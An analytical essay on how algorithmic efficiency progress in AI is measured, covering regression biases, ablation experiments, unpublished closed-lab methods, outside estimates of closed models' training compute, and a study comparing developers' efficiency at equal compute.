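Here β is the benefit of more data, β_year is the improvement that comes with time, Y₀ is the reference year and ε is how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of progress is β_year / β. Ho and colleagues in effect fit this equation without the last term. If developers with large datasets tend to have a high ε, fitting the equation this way counts some of the benefit of their methods as a benefit of data, which makes β too large and the rate of progress too low. If they tend to have a low ε, the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the error in the rate has the opposite sign to the correlation between ln D and ε.

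Algorithm quality and dataset size could be positively or negatively correlated across companies. A company that is good at engineering may have both the best algorithms and the largest datasets. But a company with better algorithms may need less data. If Anthropic could beat xAI with a modest dataset and cared only about having the leading model, it would have no reason to collect a larger one.

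Whitfill gauges the size of the error by comparing two values of β. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data give about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit to published models gives about 0.04. Since β is in the denominator, a value nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast.

That factor applies to the continuous growth rate, not the annual multiple. An efficiency gain of 2.7× per year equals a continuous growth rate of about 100%. A ninth of that is 11%, or a gain of 1.12× per year, so almost all of the measured progress would disappear if the criticism were fully correct. However, Whitfill presents the calculation as a first pass and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data.

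Whitfill also ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from the study and invented differences in quality between developers. A true growth rate of 45% per year appeared as 16.5% when better methods went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and as 93% when they went with smaller ones (−0.5). The exact numbers depend on the size of those quality differences, which Whitfill had to assume, but the simulations show that ordinary correlations can halve or double the measured rate.

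Leaving out closed models could reverse the sign of the error. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably combine very large training runs with very good methods, so compute and the quality of methods may be positively correlated across all models, which would make a regression underestimate progress. When their models are excluded for lack of compute figures, the largest remaining runs include Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, while many of the most efficient remaining models come from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which used much less compute. The correlation may therefore be negative in the public sample, and the same regression would overestimate progress. Checking this would require the missing compute figures.

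### When experiments are much smaller than the frontier

Whitfill recommends experiments as one way around the problem, because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. However, academic groups can afford only tiny models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' fit. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed loss. The newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a change in how and where the network rescales its internal signals by 1.87, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05.

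These gains did not multiply. When the team reverted four components together, the model lost a factor of only 1.33, although the separate results implied 3.43. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T. The improvements they tested came to less than 10× in total, and they estimated from other papers that the untested ones added less than another factor of 10. The combined gain is therefore less than 100×, far below 22,000×.

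They attribute most of the rest to scale. To measure this, they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million, all on the same collection of web text. For each architecture they fitted the curve

loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α)

to the best results at each amount of compute. The 1.9 stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. In the latest version of the paper, α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer with the older components has an α of 0.089, so those components made little difference to the slope.

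The LSTM improves more slowly with compute than the Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage keeps growing as compute increases. It grew from 6.3× to 26× within the experiments. With the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the paper's figure for the compute frontier in 2025, the advantage would be roughly 10,000×. Doubling this to account for mixtures of experts, a gain taken from other papers, gives about the paper's total of 21,400×.

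The total gain includes a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. An influential 2020 OpenAI paper had recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The correction hardly matters for small models but reduces the compute needed at the frontier by nearly a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, this correction and the switch from LSTMs to Transformers together account for 91% of the total gain.

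To get a rate per year, Gundlach and colleagues match each year with the compute of its largest models, which grew 4.2× annually. They find a gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23× per year. The latest version of the paper lowers the total to 3,360×, or about 2.1× per year.

These rates can reflect growth in compute as well as new inventions. A developer that trained the same kind of Transformer every year with more and more compute would appear to become 63% more efficient annually when compared with an LSTM, but would show no progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* instead holds compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which lowers the 2017–2025 gain from 21,400× to 155×, or from 3.5× to 1.9× per year. A closed developer whose training runs grow quickly could therefore show rapid efficiency gains without any secret methods.

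In his article for Epoch AI, Ho objects mainly to extending the curves by five orders of magnitude or more, to 10²³ FLOP, because the way gains depend on scale may change over that range. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The experiments were small because the team had little compute, and the final runs took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017.

The latest version of the paper tests how much the extrapolation matters. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total for 2023 ranges from 485× to 35,860×. Over eleven years, that is 1.8× to 2.6× per year, so the annual rate varies much less than the total. But the test assumes that the curves keep their shape, and it can't rule out that a better-tuned LSTM would have scaled better. The team found few published studies on scaling LSTMs, and the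 loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when they turned off a single setting that earlier researchers had recommended.

Data on released models can't settle the question either. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale, but they had too few starting models across different amounts of compute.

Closed developers' lead can grow with scale if they have an unpublished method whose advantage grows with training compute. Suppose the method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and this factor doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the factor is 8. A developer that moved from the smaller scale to the larger over three years would see its lead grow by 1.6× per year without inventing anything new. If the public rate of progress were 3× per year, the rate at the closed frontier would be 4.8×.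 Outsiders who compared only models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP would find a modest and constant lead.

It isn't known whether closed developers have methods that work best at large scale, but there are reasons to expect them to look for some. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found such methods because they were scaling up compute, and that a developer with a fixed amount of compute would look for ways to improve small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. If that is right, public research is a poor guide to what the largest developers have found.

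Some published methods seem to help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixtures of experts as a fixed 2× gain, but Forethought cites one study that puts the gain at 7× for 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP. The two estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute. Although there is no clean measurement of it, Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably works better in large models, partly because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes.

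Leaving out closed models may lower the measured rate if they were trained on better data than public models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's, with public text collections from the same years. The models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and were evaluated on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At the largest size, newer data gave a gain of 12× over the whole period, and newer recipes gave 3.7×. The joint improvement was 1.57× per year, about half the usual estimate of 3×, even though it included gains from data.

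The figure is low partly because of what the experiment left out, including synthetic data and any benefit that appears only in large models or with long texts. But part of the measured gain might disappear at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering helps them a lot. Larger models may do better with more text of lower average quality, and Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Small public experiments could therefore overstate the gains that a closed flagship gets from data, though they probably understate its gains from architecture.

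### Innovations that nobody published

Experiments on public methods cannot include methods that developers keep to themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some idea of what the public record contains. Barnett used the technical reports for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they build on to list 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used, and estimated how much compute the researchers who introduced each one had needed for the experiments in their paper.

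Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they perform the same calculations more efficiently and a short test is enough to check them. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

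This suggests that a secret lead may not last long, since outsiders with modest resources could rediscover many of the same ideas. But the list is a skewed sample. Barnett chose Llama and DeepSeek because their developers had described the training in detail, and he acknowledges that the list therefore misses whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept private. He adds that these companies often work at the largest scales, so their innovations may have needed different amounts of compute. Academics are unlikely to find an idea that shows its value only in a very large experiment, and a closed developer has good reason not to publish it.

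Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute behind each published innovation grew about 2.5× per year. If that continues, a typical innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which few academic groups could afford. Closed developers' methods would then become harder to rediscover, and these developers' lead in efficiency could start to grow even if they didn't come up with new ideas any faster.

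## Estimating a closed model's training compute from outside

When a developer keeps its training compute secret, outsiders can estimate it from the chips the developer used, the model's size or the model's test scores. Each method requires assumptions about missing information, and any efficiency study that uses the resulting estimate depends on them too.

### Chips, time and utilization

A hardware estimate multiplies four numbers:

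training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

The peak speed comes from the chip's specifications and depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that developers used widely in 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. Utilization is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. Runs fall short of the peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. According to *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, utilization is typically 30–50% in large runs.

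One of Epoch AI's worked examples is iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 V100-days. The V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at 30% utilization the run took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI had published only the chip type and the chip-days, so Epoch AI assumed the number format and the utilization.

For a closed flagship, even the chip-days are a guess. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The chip count comes from a third party's estimate and from Epoch AI's own analysis of satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Adding the usual range for utilization gives a low and a high case:

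| Input | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Peak speed per chip (16-bit) | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% |
| Training compute | 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The high case is 7.6 times the low one. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the true figure is probably well inside this range if the inputs are roughly right. But the table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and training in 8-bit could have as much as doubled the total. It also assumes that the whole cluster worked on this one run.

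A model's training budget can be used to estimate its compute when the number of chips and the training time are unknown. Closed developers rarely give even vague figures, but in a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's comments that the model took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and lists it at 3.4 × 10²⁵.

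### Price, speed and a guessed token count

To produce a token, the chips running a model have to read its active parameters from memory, so a larger model is slower on the same hardware. Suppose the chips can together read 20 trillion bytes per second, each parameter takes up one byte, and a user receives 100 tokens per second. If the chips read every active parameter once per token, the model has at most 200 billion active parameters. The price of a token also helps estimate the model's size. Subtracting a guessed profit margin leaves the cost of the chip time, which limits how many operations the chips can have performed. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so this also limits the number of active parameters.

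All of these assumptions can be wrong. If each parameter takes half a byte, the limit doubles to 400 billion. It rises further if a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, a common way to speed up generation. Outsiders also don't know how many users share the chips. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the uncertainty of estimates from price and speed at a factor of two or more.

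Models of the same size can differ in speed because of their design. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the wait for the first token grows with the square of the prompt's length for GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. A comparison of their speeds could therefore depend on the prompt's length.

Researchers have also estimated the size of closed models from their outputs. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) gives lower bounds on parameter counts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports estimates with a median error of 1.48× on models of known size. In mixture-of-experts models, however, factual knowledge tracks total parameters better than it tracks active parameters, which training compute depends on.

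Even if the parameter count were known exactly, the number of training tokens would still be a guess. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 250. For a model with 200 billion active parameters, Meta's ratio gives 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Alibaba's gives 6 × 10²⁵. If the token count is estimated from a ratio like this, overestimating the parameters by a factor of two also doubles the token count, so the compute estimate is four times too high.

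### Compute inferred from test scores

Epoch AI sometimes estimates a closed model's training compute from benchmark scores when it knows too little about the model's hardware or size. It collects the scores of reference models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it thought the closed models were probably at least that efficient too.

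To test this method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For the largest Llama 3 model, the estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ and the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute because the model scored higher on benchmarks than the reference models would have with the same compute.

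More data would not fix this, because the method has to assume an efficiency in order to produce a compute figure. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, C = k ln F + b, capability C depends on compute F and on b, the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating F from C requires a value for b, which comes from the reference models:

F(estimated) = exp((C − b(reference)) / k)

Anyone who then uses this F to work out the closed model's own b gets

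b = C − k ln F(estimated) = b(reference)

Estimating a closed model's compute from the reference models' curve assumes that its developer is as efficient as they are, so any efficiency calculated from the estimate will match theirs. If the developer's methods are four times as efficient and it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate will be 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and will hide the developer's lead in efficiency. If the same curve is applied to the developer's next model, all of the improvement will look like additional compute, and the measured rate of algorithmic progress will be 1×, meaning no progress.

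Epoch AI therefore warns users to exclude these estimates from analyses of benchmarks against compute, and its database records how each estimate was made so that users can identify them. Excluding them removes much of the closed frontier of 2024, because the estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o all come from benchmarks. Filtering only by confidence might not remove them, because Epoch AI's list of the largest models rates them "Low-precision", a step above "Speculative".

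Epoch AI did not use the method for several later models. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out after the others, so its better methods would have made the compute estimate too high. Reasoning models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro use extra computation when they answer, which changes how their scores relate to training compute.

The hardware and benchmark estimates for GPT-4.5 disagree. Its benchmark scores imply 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below even the low case of the hardware estimate. If the hardware estimate is closer to the truth, GPT-4.5 got less benchmark performance from its compute than the reference models did. The benchmark estimate cannot show this, because it assumes that GPT-4.5 was as efficient as they were.

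### What Epoch AI's database covers

Epoch AI's database held more than 3,700 models in November 2026. Each entry has a confidence grade. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says the grades have represented 90% intervals since June 2024. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The grade applies to the least certain of the compute, parameter and dataset figures, so an entry with a well-known compute figure can have a low grade because its parameter count is a guess. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says that major models usually enter the database within two weeks of release, but the charts leave out those without an estimate to plot.

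The grades are partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, because the figure relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Yet GPT-4 passed Scher's filter for "Confident" and "Likely" entries.

Scher also found errors in some of Epoch AI's compute figures. The early versions of the analysis that gave rates of around 200× per year had used those figures unchanged. Incorrect entries for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B contributed to the high rates. Scher checked the models that most affected the trend lines and corrected some of their figures, and the final weighted mean was 57×. Both Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B have open weights, so compute figures can be wrong for open models too.

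Compute estimates that are far too low distort the results most, because Scher's method keeps only the lowest estimate at each capability level. An estimate that is far too high usually has no effect, unless it belongs to the first model to reach a level. For example, when Scher added the lower-graded estimates, Grok 4 became the starting point for level 50, and the rate at that level rose from 2× to about 3 × 10¹⁶ per year. The median across all levels rose from 16× to 70×.

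There is very little information on the training compute of the closed flagship models of 2026. Epoch AI's list of 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP ends in mid-2025. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, graded "Speculative". Epoch AI starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assumes that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, and reasons that Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly took more compute. In a summary of its findings from 2026, Epoch AI still names xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

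GPT-6 Astra may well have used more training compute than Grok 4. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) reports that the model's training run was OpenAI's largest yet and that its pre-training used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. That is presumably the Abilene data centre, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists Nvidia B200 and B300 chips. Each chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, 100,000 of them would complete about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 30 days and pass Grok 4's total in about two months.

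This is not an estimate of Astra's compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the run lasted. The number of chips is also only a minimum. By November 2026, the Abilene site had about four times the computing power of 100,000 such chips. Before the launch, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* repeated a social media rumour that Astra had 10 trillion parameters. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't include the number of active parameters.

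### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times as much for each new generation of GPT as for the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

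Until September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million and $2 million, so the total falls about ninefold. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because the data are limited and the saving varies between benchmarks.

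That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't have time. Scaling up this kind of post-training takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, and the experiments are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This account is plausible, but it rests on inferences about OpenAI's motives and constraints, not on compute figures from OpenAI.

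The conclusion that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at roughly a fifth of Grok 4's compute, about 10²⁶ FLOP. The hardware-based range for GPT-4.5 has a midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make GPT-5 clearly the smaller run. At the low end of that range, the two would be about equal, and on the benchmark-based estimate, GPT-5 would have used more.

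The implied rate of progress is even less certain. GPT-5 came out a little over five months after GPT-4.5 and was better at many useful tasks. If GPT-5 was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the midpoint estimate of GPT-4.5's compute implies that efficiency improved by at least 9× per year. The high estimate implies 85×, and the low estimate implies slightly less than 1×, or no progress.

Post-training compute is also hard to estimate. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumes that post-training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the model they were built on. For GPT-4o, that compute was between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so post-training a reasoning model based on it could have taken from 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute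 would match it after eight months, and a count that ignored post-training would then miss half the total. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so users who look only at the main compute figure can miss some post-training compute.

Epoch AI also asks whether a larger model's compute should count towards a smaller model's total if the developer used the larger model to write training data for the smaller one. If GPT-4.5 had helped to train GPT-5 this way, adding all of its compute would put GPT-5's total above GPT-4.5's, and the apparent gain in efficiency would disappear. As with distillation, leaving out the larger model's compute is appropriate for measuring catch-up progress but not frontier progress. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are also counted.

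Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest training run supports this, if "largest" refers to compute.

The same analysis contains a hint that efficiency at the closed frontier was improving faster than some calculations imply. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. That is growth of at most 1.6× per year, while the largest training runs grew about 5× per year. Some of the largest runs, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce models clearly better than their competitors.

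METR's time horizons and Whitfill and colleagues' slope imply an efficiency factor of 3.5× if actual compute grows fourfold per year, and about 9× if it grows only 1.6× per year. The comparison is rough because the time horizons cover 2019 to 2025 and the compute figures for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are outside estimates.

### How errors affect the annual rate

If the compute figure for one of two models is wrong by a factor of e, and the models came out T years apart, the annual efficiency factor is wrong by e^(1/T). A fivefold error at one end of a two-year trend changes the annual factor by the square root of five, or about 2.2×. A true rate of 3× per year would then appear as either 6.7× or 1.3×. These are the effects of the largest errors within each of Epoch AI's grades, and of a fivefold error for comparison:

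| Error in one compute figure | Models 6 months apart | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× ("Confident") | 9× | 3× | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| 5× | 25× | 5× | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| 10× ("Likely") | 100× | 10× | 3.2× | 1.6× |
| 31× ("Speculative") | 960× | 31× | 5.6× | 2× |

A "Speculative" compute estimate can still be somewhat useful for comparing two models five years apart, but even a "Confident" one may be useless if they are six months apart. A trend line through many models is less sensitive to errors in the estimates than a comparison of two models, provided the errors are independent.

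If outsiders overestimate the compute of every closed model by a factor of three, they will misjudge how efficient those models are but not how fast efficiency is improving, because the error cancels when the models are compared. An error that grows over time will bias the estimated rate of improvement. If post-training rises from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute over two years and every estimate leaves it out, the later model's compute will be underestimated by about half, and the estimated annual factor of efficiency improvement will be about 1.4 times too high.

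Even accurate compute figures don't make the estimate reliable over very short periods. The absurd rate of 5¹² per year came from comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5, released a month later. If the real difference in their compute were only 1.2×, which could easily separate two developers working at the same time, the calculation would still give 1.2¹², or about 9× per year, even if neither developer's methods had improved during that month.

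## Comparing developers at equal compute

If a closed developer has better methods than everyone else, its models should outscore other models trained with the same compute at about the same time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT (February 2026), is the most direct test of whether particular developers have a private lead in efficiency. It finds large differences between developers, but its results for OpenAI and Anthropic depend on an outsider's guesses of their compute.

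### The regression

Mertens and colleagues assembled 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a leaderboard that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran until March 2025. The team took test scores and parameter counts from the leaderboard and looked up training token counts by hand. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because about 770 of the leaderboard models derive from only 211 base models, and the team used each base model's token count for all its variants.

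The measure of capability is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing, the regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to it, which would raise a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect is a single number per developer that measures how well its models do, given their compute and period. The model effect is whatever remains.

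Dividing any of these effects by the slope of 0.789 turns it into orders of magnitude of compute:

M = 10^(effect / slope)

A developer with an effect of 0.789 needs a tenth of the compute that a baseline developer needs to reach the same score. The baseline is a group of small developers outside the ten that the study names.

### How much progress developers shared

The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692, measured against October 2022 to September 2023. This gives M = 7.5×, meaning that reaching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the annual efficiency factor is roughly 3.5×. But the effect for the period in between is 0.702, so on these estimates all of the progress came between the first and second periods.

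The team also ran the regression on the ten major developers alone, and on the larger and smaller halves of those developers' models. The coefficients imply very different rates:

| Sample | Models | Slope | Shared progress, first to last period | Per year | OpenAI's efficiency relative to Meta's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× | 3.5× | 2.2× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× | 1.6× | 1.8× |
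| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51× | 11× | 31× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× | 1.4× | No OpenAI models |

The half of the sample with the larger models contains every OpenAI and Anthropic model, and random errors in their compute figures would flatten the slope, which would inflate all the compute factors. This could exaggerate the results from that half, in which efficiency appears to improve fastest near the frontier and OpenAI appears far ahead of Meta. The figures of 2.2× and 1.7× have a different weakness, since neither is statistically distinguishable from no shared progress.

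### Which developers get most from their compute

These are the developer effects in the full sample, with each range calculated from the standard error while holding the slope at 0.789:

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61× | 41× to 92× |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60× | 37× to 99× |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23× | 9× to 57× |
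| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13× | 0.2× to 950× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10× | 0.2× to 550× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9× | 0.2× to 380× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7× | 2× to 22× |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6× | 2× to 19× |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5× | 1× to 23× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3× | 0.6× to 8× |

The estimated effect for OpenAI is 0.805. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.02, and 10^1.02 is about 10, which would make OpenAI about 10 times as efficient as a typical small developer. The 95% range of the effect is −0.55 to 2.16, which converts in the same way to 0.2× to 550×. OpenAI could therefore be one-fifth as efficient or hundreds of times more efficient, and the result for Anthropic is no more useful.

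Even these ranges are too narrow. OpenAI's models probably used thousands of times as much compute as the baseline developers' models, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in OpenAI's effect. If the true slope is lower, OpenAI's effect is larger and each unit of it is also worth more compute, which pushes the upper end well past 550×. The ranges for Nvidia and Microsoft are misleadingly tight because the standard errors leave out the chance that these developers' few models were unusual. This happens because the team clustered its standard errors by developer, and the regression fits each developer's effect to the average of its own models.

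In the central estimates, the two highest factors belong not to closed developers but to Nvidia and Microsoft, which have both released small models trained with help from larger ones. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the result on the larger model's outputs. The study puts Minitron's training compute at 10^21.4 FLOP, enough to train 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, so it counts the retraining but not the compute used to train the original model. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage, but a 60× factor obtained this way is weak evidence of how efficiently Microsoft could train a flagship model.

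The same problem affects the estimate of catch-up progress. Among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

OpenAI's models may also have benefited from teacher models. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, published at the model's launch, reports that OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. Any gain from this would count towards OpenAI's developer effect, even though it came from compute spent on GPT-4.5.

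Differences within a company are large too. After accounting for compute, period and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Across all 809 models, developer effects explain 14% of the variation in scores, compute explains 32% and model effects explain 47%. On MATH Level 5, a test of hard competition mathematics, the spread within developers is 186×, so a few models are a poor guide to what a developer can do.

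### Where the closed models' compute comes from

The parameter and token counts of 16 models, including the large closed ones, come from LifeArchitect.AI, a website run by the analyst Alan D. Thompson. Thompson (2026) lists his inputs as prices, chip supply, comparisons with open models, rumours, private information from developers, and the jump in scores between generations on benchmarks including MMLU-Pro. This is partly circular, because a high MMLU-Pro score may raise a model's compute estimate, and the regression then attributes the score to compute.

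Alan Thompson puts the error in the parameter estimates at about a factor of two. The token estimate starts from a ratio of tokens to parameters, so the two errors can compound. Some of the guesses have held up well. In November 2025, xAI's chief executive confirmed the figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and Grok 4. Others have changed a lot, such as the entry for GPT-5, which rose from 300 billion parameters in December 2025 to 3 trillion by June 2026.

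The compute estimate that matters most is for GPT-4.5, the highest-scoring model in the study. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6 FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁷. At 50% utilization and 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100s would need about two and a half years to do that much computation, compared with 165 days in the high case of Epoch AI's hardware estimate. Training in 8-bit could halve the time, but it would still take far longer than 165 days.

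Part of the excess may come from counting inactive parameters. The site's *Models Table* (2026), which counts total rather than active parameters for mixtures of experts, lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the open model Trinity Large from its 13 billion active parameters. Using all 400 billion would give a figure 31 times as high. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's architecture, so outsiders can't correct for this.

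### How much of the frontier's progress came from scale

The study's best-known result is that scale explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It comes from comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with GPT-4.5. Their scores, corrected for guessing, are 30.2% and 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. At a slope of 0.789, the increase in compute from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP contributes 2.9, more than the entire gain. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects adds 0.3. The remaining −1.3 is the model effect. Scale accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

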